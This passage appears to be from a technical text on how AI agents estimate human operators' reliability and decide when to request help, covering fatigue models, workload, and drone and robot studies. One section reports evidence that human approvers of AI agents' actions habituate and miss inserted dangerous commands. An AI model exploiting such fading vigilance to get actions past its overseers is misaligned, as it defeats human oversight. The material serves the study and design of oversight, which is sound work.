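If the designer sets aside random trials for testing, every operator will appear in both the fitting data and the test data, so the test will measure how well the model predicts operators whose data it was fitted to. To measure how well it predicts a new operator, the designer has to leave out all of one operator's trials, fit the model to everyone else's, and predict the left-out operator's outcomes one at a time, updating after each. The designer then repeats this for every operator.

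The table compares three ways of estimating reliability for the five operators with 20 trials each, using the log-likelihood of each held-out record (closer to zero is better). Complete pooling uses the other four operators' average throughout. Separate estimates start from a Beta(1, 1) prior, and partial pooling starts from a group prior fitted to the other four operators.

| Held-out operator | Complete pooling | Separate estimates | Partial pooling |
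|---|---|---|---|
| 19 of 20 | −9.6 | −6.0 | −6.3 |
| 17 of 20 | −10.3 | −10.1 | −9.5 |
| 15 of 20 | −11.4 | −12.7 | −12.3 |
| 10 of 20 | −16.7 | −15.2 | −15.4 |
| 9 of 20 | −18.3 | −15.1 | −15.6 |
| Total | −66 | −59 | −59 |

Complete pooling is clearly the worst. Partial pooling only ties with separate estimates overall, because these operators differ so much that data from four of them reveal little about the fifth. It does better for the two operators nearest the average and slightly worse for the three at the extremes, which the totals don't show.

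With many operators, it is quicker to leave out a batch at a time. Nanavati and colleagues split their data into five parts and predicted the responses of people the model had not seen. The model assumed average helpfulness for a person's first request, then used the value of h that best fitted their responses so far. It predicted 78% of responses correctly, compared with 70% without individual differences and 71% without circumstances. A model with neither, which in effect always predicted that the person would not help, scored 69%. Either factor alone therefore improved accuracy very little, and most of the gain came from combining them.

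Holding out individual operators tests the agent only on newcomers who resemble its existing operators. Tailor and colleagues' five new experts, for example, were simulated by the same method as the training experts. If an agent trained on laboratory staff will work with warehouse staff, the designer should hold out a whole site or occupation and expect worse forecasts.

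## Tracking reliability that changes during the work

An operator's success rate changes during a shift as they tire, learn, get overloaded or stop paying attention, so an agent's estimate can still be wrong even when it has correctly identified who is on duty. The estimates described so far assume a constant rate, so they give a result from this morning the same weight as one from a minute ago.

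### Why an average over a shift misleads

Suppose an operator succeeds 90% of the time when alert and 30% of the time when tired, and tires halfway through a shift of 20 tasks. The operator's average is 60%, the same as the autonomous controller's rate. An agent that relies on this average expects 12 successes whether it assigns the tasks to the operator or the controller. If it gave the first ten tasks to the operator and the rest to the controller, it could expect 9 + 6 = 15. Relying on the average is the same mistake as complete pooling, except that it merges one person's good and bad hours instead of two people.

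Fatigue, overload and learning change an operator's reliability in different ways. Fatigue builds up with work and goes away with rest. Overload depends on how many tasks arrive at once and can end as soon as the queue shortens. Learning raises reliability, but a newcomer's early failures still lower their average after they have mastered the job.

Psychologists use the term "vigilance decrement" for a change in performance during long, repetitive watching tasks. Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues (2014), in *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*, define it as a fall in sensitivity (more missed cases) or a rise in specificity (fewer false alarms) with time on task. A single success rate can hide this shift completely. In the school bus example, an assistant who started the day like D and ended it like C would be right 90% of the time throughout, but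 would go from missing 2 in 20 active buses to missing 8 in 20.

### Sliding windows and fatigue schedules

The simplest remedy is to forget old results. Rigter and colleagues did this for a controller that was still learning, and an agent can do the same for a person by keeping only the last n trials. Choosing n is difficult because a shorter window responds to changes sooner but gives a noisier estimate. If an operator's success rate drops from 0.9 to 0.3, the average over the window falls to 0.6 only when about half its trials come from after the drop. With a window of 50 trials, this takes 25 tasks and loses 7.5 successes compared with using the controller. With a window of 10, it takes 5 tasks and loses 1.5. However, while the operator is still alert, the observed rate has a standard deviation of 0.09 with 10 trials and 0.04 with 50.

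A windowed estimate also drops only after the operator has failed. Once the agent stops handing over to the operator, no new trials arrive, so the estimate stays low even if the operator has since recovered.

Another remedy is to assume a schedule of fatigue. Feng, Wiltsche and colleagues (2015), in *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems Interacting With Human Operators*, planned routes for a drone whose operator aims its camera at points on a road network. (A journal version followed as *Synthesis of Human-in-the-Loop Control Protocols for Autonomous Systems* (2016).) If a picture is bad, the drone has to circle and try again. The model counts the camera tasks that the operator has done, k, and the chance of a good picture is

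p(k) = p(0) if k < T, and f × p(0) if k ≥ T,

where T is the fatigue threshold and f is a discount between 0 and 1. In the main example p(0) is 0.9 when the workload is low and 0.8 when it is high, and each level is equally likely. With T = 10 and f = 0.7, the two figures drop to 0.63 and 0.56 once the count reaches ten.

Because the agent can always read the counter, it can plan the whole mission around the exact point at which the operator will tire. Missions took longer when operators tired earlier or more severely. When the researchers plotted mission time against the risk of flying through dangerous areas, fatigue seemed to matter less than the operator's initial accuracy. They had no data from real operators and used what they call "some fictional numbers", chosen to match trends in human-factors research. One study they cite found that response rates in watching tasks began to fall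 after as little as three minutes and levelled off at 70 to 80% of the starting rate.

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) replaces the sudden drop with a curve in which accuracy rises during a warm-up, peaks, and then declines along an S-shaped path towards a minimum. In one example, accuracy starts at 0.8, peaks at 0.95 and tends towards 0.5. In a session of 200 cases, the peak would come after 5 cases and the midpoint of the decline after 100. Only cases given to the human add to fatigue, so each referral makes the next one slightly less valuable, and the system learns to save the human for cases that need one. The model assumes no recovery until the next session. The human experts in the tests are simulated from these same curves, so the results are not evidence that real experts follow them.

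A schedule does not need outcomes, so it works even when results arrive late or not at all. Without them, however, it cannot adjust for an operator who slept badly the night before. Costen and colleagues object to the fixed threshold because people differ in how much work they can do before they tire.

### Inferring a hidden state from results

Costen and colleagues instead treat the operator's condition as hidden and infer it from what happens. Each operator has a set of performance profiles, such as alert and tired, and is in exactly one of them at any time. For each profile, a model gives the probability of each possible change in the environment when that operator is in control. These models require data on how the operator performs in each condition.

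Two more models describe how the profile changes. The active model applies while the operator is in control, and the dormant model applies while the operator is not. This lets the framework represent an operator who tires while working and recovers while resting, or one who loses concentration because the machine has been doing everything.

Together these form a mixed-observability MDP, a POMDP in which the agent observes only part of the state. Here it observes the environment and keeps a belief about the operators' profiles. The agent only chooses who takes control next. Because only the profiles are hidden, the problem is easier to solve than an ordinary POMDP, where any part of the state might be hidden.

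Results in the environment are the agent's only evidence about the operator. It doesn't use an eye tracker or heart monitor, or ask people how they feel. The 2016 car design that allowed for inattentive drivers, by contrast, used signals such as beeps to check on them. Relying on results avoids having to model what a sensor reading implies about a person's state of mind, but the agent learns about an operator only when that operator acts.

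In their main example a drone must take a good photograph at each of four waypoints. The human succeeds with probability 0.9 when alert and 0.3 when tired, and the autonomous controller with probability 0.6. Suppose that the agent's belief that the human is alert is 0.8. Its forecast for the next photograph is

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78,

so it hands over. The photograph is bad. An alert human would fail with probability 0.1 and a tired one with probability 0.7, so the new belief is

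(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.08 / 0.22 = 0.36.

The forecast drops to 0.36 × 0.9 + 0.64 × 0.3 = 0.52, which is below 0.6, so the controller should take the next photograph. The decision changes at a belief of 0.5.

So far this is the calculation that told operators A and B apart. The new step is that the human may tire while working. If half of all operators tire within seven tasks, the probability of staying alert through any one task is

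(1/2)^(1/7) = 0.906.

Costen and colleagues call seven the average number of tasks before the human tires, but under their formula seven is the half-life and the average is 10.6. After each task the human does, the agent updates its belief using the result, then multiplies the probability of "alert" by 0.906. After the bad photograph, the probability of "alert" becomes 0.36 × 0.906 = 0.33, and the forecast becomes 0.50.

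The table shows how different results change an initial belief of 0.8. For illustration, the human takes the second photograph even where the forecast favours the controller.

| Results | Belief that the human is alert | Forecast for the human | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.80 | 0.78 | Human |
| Success | 0.84 | 0.80 | Human |
| Failure | 0.33 | 0.50 | Controller |
| Success, then failure | 0.38 | 0.53 | Controller |
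| Failure, then success | 0.54 | 0.62 | Human |

The order of the results made no difference when the success rate was constant, but here it changes the decision, because an operator who has just succeeded was probably alert a moment ago. The agent gives old results less weight without anyone having to choose a window length. During an unbroken run of successes, its belief that the operator is alert levels off at about 0.86 instead of approaching certainty, and a single failure then brings it below 0.5.

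Whether the agent calls on the operator again depends on the dormant model. In the drone example, a tired operator never recovers, so the belief stays at 0.33 once the controller takes over, and under this simple rule the agent never calls on the operator again. If a tired operator had a 10% chance of recovering during each task spent resting, the belief would pass 0.5 after three tasks and the agent would call on the operator again.

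### The drone experiments

Costen and colleagues compared how much petrol three policies used over 2,000 simulated missions. Each repeated photograph used 20 units and each flight between points used 60. The first policy maintained a belief about the human's state, which began as certainty that the human was alert, and planned ahead by sampling possible futures. The second used Feng and colleagues' assumption that the human tires after a fixed number of tasks. The third modelled tiring as random, but estimated the human's state by sampling from the fatigue model, without using the results of the photographs.

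The policy with a belief used the least petrol when all three policies had the right fatigue rate. The averages all lay between about 520 and 545 units, and the savings were small because most of the petrol went on flying. With only the controller, a mission needs 2.7 repeat photographs on average, which use 53 units. A human who stayed alert throughout would reduce this to 9 units, while a tired one would raise it to 187. Trusting a tired operator therefore wastes much more petrol than not using an alert one.

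This helps to explain the results of the second test, in which the policies assumed a half-life of seven tasks while the true value ranged from 1 to 13. When the human tired sooner than assumed, the fixed schedule kept giving them work and used far more petrol. The belief-based policy stopped giving them work after receiving bad photographs, so its petrol use stayed closer to that of a policy given the true rate. The agent does not need an accurate fatigue rate if it receives results quickly and has an accurate model of how well the operator performs in each state.

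The simulation also gives the method its biggest advantage on that second condition, because the simulated human had exactly the two states in the agent's model and exactly the success rates that the agent used. Costen and colleagues based these rates on hypothetical numbers from the example by Feng and colleagues. A simulation can show that the calculation works if people behave like the model, but not whether real operators switch abruptly between two states or decline gradually, how fast they recover, or whether an agent could learn the two success rates from a log that doesn't record who was tired.

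### Measuring the effect of workload

*Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan, 2025) provides data on overload from real people. Volunteers classified objects on a simulated radar screen as hostile or not by clicking on each object, reading its speed, altitude and other details, and following a printed decision tree. A person who followed the tree perfectly would recognise 87% of hostile objects (the true positive rate) and raise false alarms on 4.6% of the others (the false positive rate).

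In the first experiment, 28 people each did 24 rounds of two minutes, with 6, 9, 12 or 15 objects per round in random order. They could rest between rounds, so that fatigue would not affect the results, and the objects were of similar difficulty at every load. The system labelled any unfinished objects at random. The measured rates were within 0.1 of a very simple model, in which a person classifies one object every 12 seconds and runs out of time after ten. That model gives these rates:

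| Objects in two minutes | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 or 9 | 0.87 | 0.05 |
| 12 | 0.81 | 0.12 |
| 15 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| Automated classifier, any number | 0.81 | 0.18 |

At 15 objects the human is worse than the machine in both respects. In this model, the decline comes entirely from tasks that people don't finish, which are given random labels. Their judgement stays as good as before. Overload therefore reduces people's availability but not their accuracy, as it did for Waymo's assistants during the power cut. The true effect of overload may be larger than the table shows, because the researchers discarded the data of ten participants who had completed less than 55% of their tasks.

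The second experiment used the measured rates to decide which objects to refer to a person. For each object, the machine calculates a referral index, which is the expected cost of its own best decision minus the expected cost of the human's decision at a given load. A missed hostile object costs 12 and a false alarm costs 8. If the machine assigns an object a 0.4 probability of being hostile, its own decision has an expected cost of 4.8 either way. Using the rates in the table, the human's expected cost is 0.8 with 9 objects and 2.2 with 15, so referring is worthwhile at both loads. If the probability is 0.05, the machine's expected cost is 0.6. The human's is 0.4 with 9 objects but 1.7 with 15, so referring is worthwhile only at the lighter load. For every possible load, the machine calculates the indices and selects the objects with the highest ones. It then picks the load with the largest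 total saving.

Kaza and colleagues compared this rule with one that always referred seven objects chosen at random. Of 15 new participants, 14 provided usable data. Each worked on the same 12 batches of 30 objects under both rules. The referral index led to lower costs (t = 25.6, p < 0.001).

The result is strong evidence for choosing carefully which tasks to refer, but weaker evidence for adjusting the load, because both rules already used the measured effect of load to decide how many objects a person should get. In the researchers' simulations, a rule that chose objects by their index but always referred the same number did almost as well as the full method. A designer could therefore get most of the benefit by measuring the load at which people start to fall behind and staying below it.

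### People who approve AI agents' actions

Many AI agents now ask a person to approve actions, such as running a command or sending a file, before carrying them out. The operator must catch the rare bad proposal among many good ones. Habituation, a weakening response to something repeated, is most likely in this kind of work.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic's post about its coding agent, describes a test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and its rate did not change with session length.

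Anthropic published these results to justify replacing human approval with the classifier, and the testers were not protecting their own code. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the drop from 17% to 5% compares different people at different points. Those who reached 50 requests may have been quicker and less careful from the start. Still, the overall rate is so low that an agent would be badly wrong to assume its approver is reliable. In real use, people approve 97% of individual requests but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so the same users can be much more demanding when they review a plan.

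Longer-term evidence comes from software projects on GitHub, where people review code changes proposed by AI agents. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 of these reviews over seven months, with at least ten reviews per person. Between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of reviews that asked for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Reviewers' comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between their first tenth of reviews and their last. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over a similar period, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient.

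Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. But this doesn't establish that reviewers got worse, since better code would also get more approvals and need fewer comments. The agents received updates during the study, and the researchers had no measure of code quality. The typical wait for a review also grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which points to a growing backlog.

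Sending a reviewer more requests may even make a system less safe. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who is perfect for the first 25 requests, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%. When the agent asked about all 125 actions in the test set, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it asked about only the riskiest 64% of actions. Turan states that this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve and calls for a study with real people.

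Inferring a reviewer's hidden state from ordinary results works poorly for approvals. If 1 in 100 proposals is dangerous, a reviewer who approves everything is right 99% of the time. A careful reviewer who catches 80% of the dangerous ones, with no false alarms, is right 99.8% of the time. Telling them apart would take hundreds of requests, and the agent might learn of a wrong approval only after the damage is done.

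Deliberately wrong proposals solve this problem. In the working draft *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) suggest that banks periodically insert proposals that are wrong but harmless, intercept them before they take effect, and record how many the reviewers catch. Suppose an attentive reviewer catches 80% of these and an inattentive one 40%, and the agent starts with a probability of 0.8 that the reviewer is attentive. One missed test lowers that probability to 0.57, and a second lowers it to 0.31. Hsu and colleagues also recommend tracking how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal. These measures need no test proposals, but a fast approval may just mean the case was easy.

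The tests have to resemble normal work. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers 12 proposals each, half of them unsafe. With a conventional approval prompt, participants stopped 45% of the unsafe proposals, compared with 13.6% in Anthropic's test. The tasks differed, but people probably also check more carefully when half the proposals are unsafe. With a screen that restated the user's original instructions and described the combined effect of the agent's steps, participants stopped 76%, but they took twice as long and refused slightly more of the safe proposals. A catch rate measured with one interface is therefore a poor guide to how well the same person would do with another.

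### Telling fatigue from low skill and harder tasks

In the drone example, a failure could mean only bad luck or fatigue, but a real agent has to consider more explanations. Suppose that a tired expert, a fresh novice and a fresh expert with unusually hard tasks would each succeed 30% of the time. A run of failures raises the odds of all three relative to a fresh expert with normal tasks, but it doesn't change their odds relative to one another. An agent that models only fatigue will attribute the failures to fatigue in all three cases.

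The cause matters for the next task even though the forecast for the human is 0.3 in every case. If the tasks have become harder, the controller's success rate has probably fallen below 0.6 as well, and switching to it may not help. The right response afterwards also depends on the cause. A tired expert needs a break, a novice needs training or easier work, and a hard task may need a second person.

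The order of results helps to separate fatigue from low skill. For example, one operator might start alert and tire with a half-life of seven tasks, while another has a constant success rate of 0.5. Five successes followed by five failures are about 11 times as likely from the tiring operator as from the constant one. The reverse order is about 110 times as likely from the constant operator, even though the total is still 5 out of 10. The reverse order would also fit an operator who is learning.

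Order alone cannot rule out harder tasks, which might also have arrived in the middle of the shift. For that the agent needs other observations:

| Observation | Fatigue | Low skill | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results earlier in the shift | Better | Just as poor | Better if those tasks were easier |
| Results after a break | Recover | Stay poor | Stay poor |
| An easy task with a known answer | Worse than when fresh | No worse than usual | Normal |
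| Other operators on the same tasks | Normal | Normal | Worse |

The data for the last row is often the easiest to collect, and the controller can stand in for the other operators if it attempts some of the same tasks. Overload looks like fatigue in most of these rows, but it rises with queue length rather than hours worked, and often appears first as late or missing answers.

Comparing an operator's performance before and after a break may not be conclusive, because the work may also change during the break. Mixing tasks of known difficulty into the shift at random times avoids this problem. Kaza and colleagues could attribute their results to workload because they randomised the load, kept the difficulty similar and let people rest. Yu and colleagues had to use reviews as they occurred, so they could not tell whether reviewers had become habituated or the code had improved.

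## Deciding when to ask the operator

In practice, an agent should hand over control only when the operator's chance of success exceeds the autonomous controller's by enough to justify taking up the operator's time.

### The request threshold

Let a request cost d and a failure cost f, in the same units. If the operator succeeds with probability p and the controller with probability c, the expected cost of one task is

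d + f(1 − p) if the agent asks

f(1 − c) if it doesn't.

Asking is cheaper when f(p − c) is greater than d, which means

p − c > d/f.

Rigter and colleagues set a penalty of 1 for asking the operator and 5 for a failure, so the operator's success rate must exceed the controller's by more than 20 percentage points to justify asking. If the controller succeeds 60% of the time, the operator must succeed more than 80% of the time. If the controller succeeds more than 80% of the time, even a perfect operator is not worth asking.

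The required gap is larger if the operator doesn't answer every request. If the operator responds with probability v and the agent otherwise falls back on the controller, the required gap becomes d/(vf). An operator who answers 70% of requests would have to beat the controller by 0.29 instead of 0.2.

### What a wrong estimate costs

With these costs, the running example looks like this:

| Success rate the agent uses | Expected cost if it asks | Expected cost if it doesn't | Saving from asking |
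|---|---|---|---|
| Operator A, 0.9 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Operator B, 0.5 | 3.5 | 2.0 | −1.5 |
| Pooled, 0.7 | 2.5 | 2.0 | −0.5 |

An agent that uses the pooled rate predicts a loss of 0.5 from every request, so it never asks. This is the right decision for B, but the agent misses a gain of 0.5 on every task when A is on duty.

If a failure cost 20 instead of 5, the required gap would shrink to 0.05 and the pooled rate would meet it. The agent would then ask both operators, saving 5 per task with A and losing 3 per task with B. The same pooled rate therefore leads to too few requests when a failure costs 5 and too many when it costs 20.

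An error in the estimate matters only if it puts the operator on the wrong side of the threshold, which is 0.8 when a failure costs 5:

| True rate | Estimate | Size of error | Decision | Loss per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.40 | Don't ask (right) | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.31 | Ask (wrong) | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.79 | 0.11 | Don't ask (wrong) | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.09 | Ask (right) | 0 |

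The largest error in the table causes no loss, while one about a quarter of its size causes a loss of 0.5 per task. A wrong decision causes a loss of f times the distance between the true rate and the threshold. In that case the threshold lies between the estimate and the true rate, so the loss cannot exceed f times the error. An error of 0.02 causes a loss of at most 0.1 per task here, but the loss could reach 20 if f, the loss from a failure, were 1,000.

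The agent can also lose more by overrating the operator than by underrating them. It loses 4 per task if it overrates an operator who always fails, but only 1 if it underrates a perfect one. In *Learning to Trust*, Asmar and Kochenderfer (2025) found a similar asymmetry in simulations of an agent that receives advice about which action to take. In one task, a rover had to decide which rocks to sample. Its average score was 21.6 without advice. With a weak adviser, it scored 23.6 if it knew how weak the adviser was, but only 15.0 if it took the adviser for a strong one. With a strong adviser, it scored 27.9 if it knew this and 26.9 if it took the adviser for a weak one. Overrating the adviser also did more harm than underrating in the other two tasks, though the difference was smaller.

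One agent started without knowing the adviser's quality and kept a belief over five possible levels. It scored 23.6 with the weak adviser and 27.8 with the strong one, almost as high as if it had known the adviser's quality from the start.

### Asking in order to learn

The one-step rule ignores how the result of a request also improves later decisions. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the value of information as how much a signal would reduce expected loss if the decision-maker used it optimally.

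If an agent knows only that A and B are equally likely to be on duty, its best choice is the controller, at a cost of 2 per task. If it knew who was on duty, its cost would be 1.5 with A and 2 with B, or 1.75 on average. Knowing the operator's identity therefore saves 0.25 per task, so a login system should cost no more than that.

A single request is much less informative. Even after a success, the forecast is only 0.76, too low to justify another request. A second success raises it to 0.81, which is enough. Asking in order to learn is therefore worthwhile only if enough tasks remain.

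Suppose the agent asks until the operator first fails, then uses the controller for the rest of the shift. The expected total saving, compared with never asking, is:

| Tasks left | If A is on duty | If B is on duty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.05 | −2.91 | −0.43 |
| 10 | 3.26 | −3.00 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 4.39 | −3.00 | 0.70 |
| 50 | 4.97 | −3.00 | 0.99 |

With nine or more tasks left, the agent should start asking, although it expects to lose 0.5 on the first request. B soon fails, which limits the loss, while A usually goes on succeeding for some time. A rule that forgave one failure after a long run of successes would save more. (Since the agent sees the operator's results only when it asks, rules like these also bias its records.)

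There are two general ways to build this reasoning into an agent. The simpler is an optimism bonus, which adds a multiple of the estimate's standard deviation to the estimate. With a Beta(1, 1) prior, a newcomer with 3 successes in 4 trials and a veteran with 67 in 100 both have an estimated success rate of 0.67, but the standard deviation is 0.18 for the newcomer and 0.05 for the veteran. A bonus of one standard deviation raises the newcomer's figure to 0.84 and the veteran's to 0.71, so the agent asks only the newcomer. The bonus shrinks as results come in, but it doesn't depend on how many tasks remain, so the agent may spend the last task of a shift learning something it will never use.

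The other way is Bayes-adaptive planning, in which the agent treats its belief as part of the state and works out how each possible result would change its later choices. The calculation for A and B is a small example. For larger problems, an algorithm called BAMCP draws a possible skill level from the belief, simulates what would happen if that level were correct, and repeats this many times to build a tree of possible histories. With enough samples, it approaches the optimal balance between learning about the operator and acting on the current belief, so it needs no bonus, but it requires a lot of computation.

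### One operator and several robots

When several robots share an operator, helping one means not helping the others. *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance* (Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2021) describes a fleet of delivery robots that sometimes get stuck and need a person to free them. It assumes that all operators are identical and that the system knows every robot's chance of success at each point on its route, with and without help.

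Planning for all the robots together becomes impractical as the fleet grows, so Dahiya and colleagues computed a number called the Whittle index for each robot separately. The index is the extra penalty for getting help at which the robot would do equally well with or without it. For a single task in the running example, the index is 0.5 with operator A and −1.5 with operator B, the same as the net benefit of asking. Their method assigns the available operators to the robots with the highest positive indices.

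The index is valid only if raising the charge never leads a robot to use help in a situation where it previously worked alone. Dahiya and colleagues derived conditions that guarantee this. In simulations with up to four robots and two operators, the method came within about 13% of the lowest possible cost. The system can compute the indices in advance, so the method takes almost no time to run, but indices computed from the wrong success rates stay wrong for the whole mission.

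The bidding system of Costen and colleagues addresses this problem. It has one operator, whose success at each task depends on one or more hidden skills. The robots share a belief about those skills. At each step, every robot uses BAMCP to plan its own task as if it could have the operator whenever it wanted. If its best next action requires the operator, it submits a bid:

bid = expected total reward if the operator acts now − expected total reward if the robot acts now.

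A central controller assigns the operator to the robot with the highest positive bid, and the other robots continue without help. The shared belief is then updated from the result using the polynomial method, and the robots bid again.

A robot that plans only for itself places too little value on information. It ignores the benefit to the other robots, and it can't foresee what they will discover about the operator in the meantime. Costen and colleagues therefore had each robot plan only a short way ahead and assume no help after that. This saves computation but also hides the later benefits of learning, so they added a bonus for reducing uncertainty:

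new reward = (1 − α) × ordinary reward + α × (current variance − expected variance after the action).

The variance is that of the belief about the operator's skills, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the bonus.

In the earlier example, the operator's hidden skill t affects success at task 2 three times as strongly as at task 1. Under a uniform prior, the variance of t is 0.083, and the operator has a 55% chance of success at either task. Watching the operator attempt task 1 reduces the variance by 0.0025 on average, while watching task 2 reduces it by 0.023, nine times as much. The robot with task 2 therefore receives a larger bonus and, all else being equal, bids higher.

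Costen and colleagues tested the bonus on two robots with ten tasks each. Most of the first robot's tasks had low rewards but revealed a lot about the operator. A few of the second robot's tasks had high rewards and depended strongly on the operator's skill. The robots could therefore learn about the operator from the first robot's tasks, where little reward was at stake, and use that information for the second robot's tasks. With α between 0.4 and 0.6, bidding did as well as a planner that considered both robots together. With a low α the robots learned too little about the operator, and with a high α they made too little use of what they had learned. The joint planner took 10.5 minutes per decision with two robots and about 193 minutes with three, while bidding took 2 minutes with two robots.

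They then compared bidding with Dahiya and colleagues' fixed indices on four robots crossing a simulated city. Each route had eight segments. The reward was −2 for attempting a segment, −4 for getting stuck, and −0.75 for human help. The operator's true success rates were drawn at random from a range, and both methods were given only that range. The average reward was −132.07 with bidding and −200.44 with the fixed indices. In a more general version on a grid, bidding did better with every fleet size from two to eight robots.

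These results support learning about the operator during the mission, but they don't show how much of the gain came from learning, because the bidding robots also replanned at every step, for up to two minutes per bid. The other method followed a policy computed once in about 15 seconds. Both experiments were simulations in which the operator's skill never changed.

The best weight for the bonus also depends on the task. In the city, Costen and colleagues set α to 0.99 because the variance is small compared with the rewards. At that setting, a reward of −2 counts as −0.02, about the same size as the bonus for watching task 2 in the example. Using the 0.4 to 0.6 range from the first experiment would have made the bonus almost irrelevant.

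### Learned requests in a study with people

*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* provides some evidence from real operators. Its alert policy learned from 134 simulated missions in which a robot explored tunnels. The policy's network was also trained to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and how much after human help. These two predictions correspond to c and p in the request threshold.

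Twenty people then supervised a real four-legged robot while also checking the objects it had detected. With the learned policy, the robot explored 678 m² on average and sent 10.7 alerts. With a simple rule that sent an alert whenever the robot stopped moving or exploring, it explored 596 m² and sent 17.0 alerts. Without alerts, it explored 569 m². With the learned policy, 63% of alerts led to a useful intervention, compared with 47% with the simple rule. Participants also reported the lowest workload with the learned policy.

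In simulation, the learned policy also beat LinUCB, a method with an optimism bonus, by 232 m² to 224 m² with expert users and 217 m² to 206 m² with novices. However, the researchers kept LinUCB's parameters fixed during the missions. It made extra requests when uncertain but learned nothing from the answers, so this was not a fair test of optimism.

### Busy reviewers and transfers of authority

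Many systems send difficult cases to a team of reviewers, and each new case makes the others wait longer. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, therefore let the cost of a request grow with the queue. Their system escalates a case when

expected cost of automation ≥ review fee + shadow price,

where the shadow price is the long-run cost of adding one more case to the queue. In the running example, a shadow price above 0.5 would make even operator A not worth asking.

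In one simulation, ten cases arrived each minute and there were enough reviewers for 7.5. The cost of the machine's errors sometimes doubled, as it might after a change in the data. A fixed threshold had an average cost of 58.4. Adjusting the threshold to the queue accounted for almost all the improvement, reducing the average cost to 27.0. Also adjusting it to the machine's reliability reduced the average cost to 26.1.

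A machine that can work on other things while it waits may do better to ask early. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, modelled several AI agents that share one person, each missing a piece of information. An agent can ask for it, search existing records, or continue with work that doesn't depend on it. Each failed search makes the next less likely to succeed. If there is a 50% chance that the records contain the answer, and each search has a 50% chance of finding it if it is there, the first search has a 25% chance of success. If that fails, the second has a 17% chance, and if both fail, the third has a 10% chance.

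One paper proves that no ranking based on each task separately can always pick the best question to answer next, because the choice depends on everything else in the queue. The paper's method estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. On 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, the method's cost averaged 0.07% above the optimum, and 18% to 31% below that of three common rules.

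Operators can also take control without a request. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) models how likely a person is to do this. Let G be the benefit of human control, h the cost to the human of taking over, and a the cost to the machine of requesting it. Without a request, the human takes over with probability q, and the expected benefit is qG − h. With a request, the human is certain to take over, and the benefit is G − h − a. Relying on the human to step in unprompted can be the best option only if q is at least h/(h + a), which is 0.6 for the paper's values of h = 0.3 and a = 0.2.

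On a simulated drone, the policy had a 6% lower cost than constant human control and an 11% lower cost than constant automation. A rule that switched to the human whenever the drone strayed too far from its target had a higher cost than either constant option, partly because it did not account for the cost of switching.

*When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) considers AI agents whose errors tend to cause further errors. In simulations that began under AI control, the human's share of control fell from 76% to 14% when the fixed cost of human control rose from 0.75 to 1.25 times its baseline.

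These models describe the queue, the machine or the cost of switching in detail, but most take the human's reliability as given. *READY or Not* (2026) is an exception that includes the probability that human review resolves a case. It lets that probability vary with the escalation threshold, since changing the threshold changes the mix of cases reviewers see.

| Model | What it assumes about the human |
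|---|---|
| Costen and colleagues | Unknown but constant skill, linked to success by a known formula |
| Dahiya and colleagues | Identical operators with known success rates |
| *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* | Helpfulness is predictable from past missions |
| Wang and Rachev | Perfect, constant accuracy and a known average speed |
| Wang and colleagues | Correct answers and a known chance of being available |
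| Banik and Hovakimyan | Known control performance and, in the test, a known chance of stepping in |
| Yan and colleagues | Costly but reliable, with checking that reduces the AI's errors |
| *READY or Not* | Review may fail, at a rate that depends on the threshold |

With the running example's costs and no queue, Wang and Rachev's rule would escalate every task to operator B because it assumes a perfect reviewer. Adding one term for the expected cost of the reviewer's mistakes would avoid this, but calculating that term requires an estimate of the individual reviewer's success rate.

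## Errors that arise because the agent chooses when to ask

An agent normally observes an operator's performance only on the tasks it hands over. If it stops asking because its estimate of the operator's reliability is low, it also stops collecting the results that could correct that estimate.

### Why underestimates last longer than overestimates

Suppose the controller succeeds on 60% of tasks and the operator on 80%. The agent knows the controller's rate and starts with a Beta(2, 1) prior for the operator's, which has a mean of 0.67. Requests carry no penalty, and the agent asks whenever its estimate of the operator's rate is at least 0.6, but never just to learn about the operator. If the operator fails the first task, the agent's belief becomes Beta(2, 2), its estimate drops to 0.5, and it never asks again. This happens to a fifth of such agents. Others stop later, for example after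 one success and two failures, and in total about 32% stop permanently. Each of these agents then completes, on average, 20 fewer tasks per hundred than if it had kept asking.

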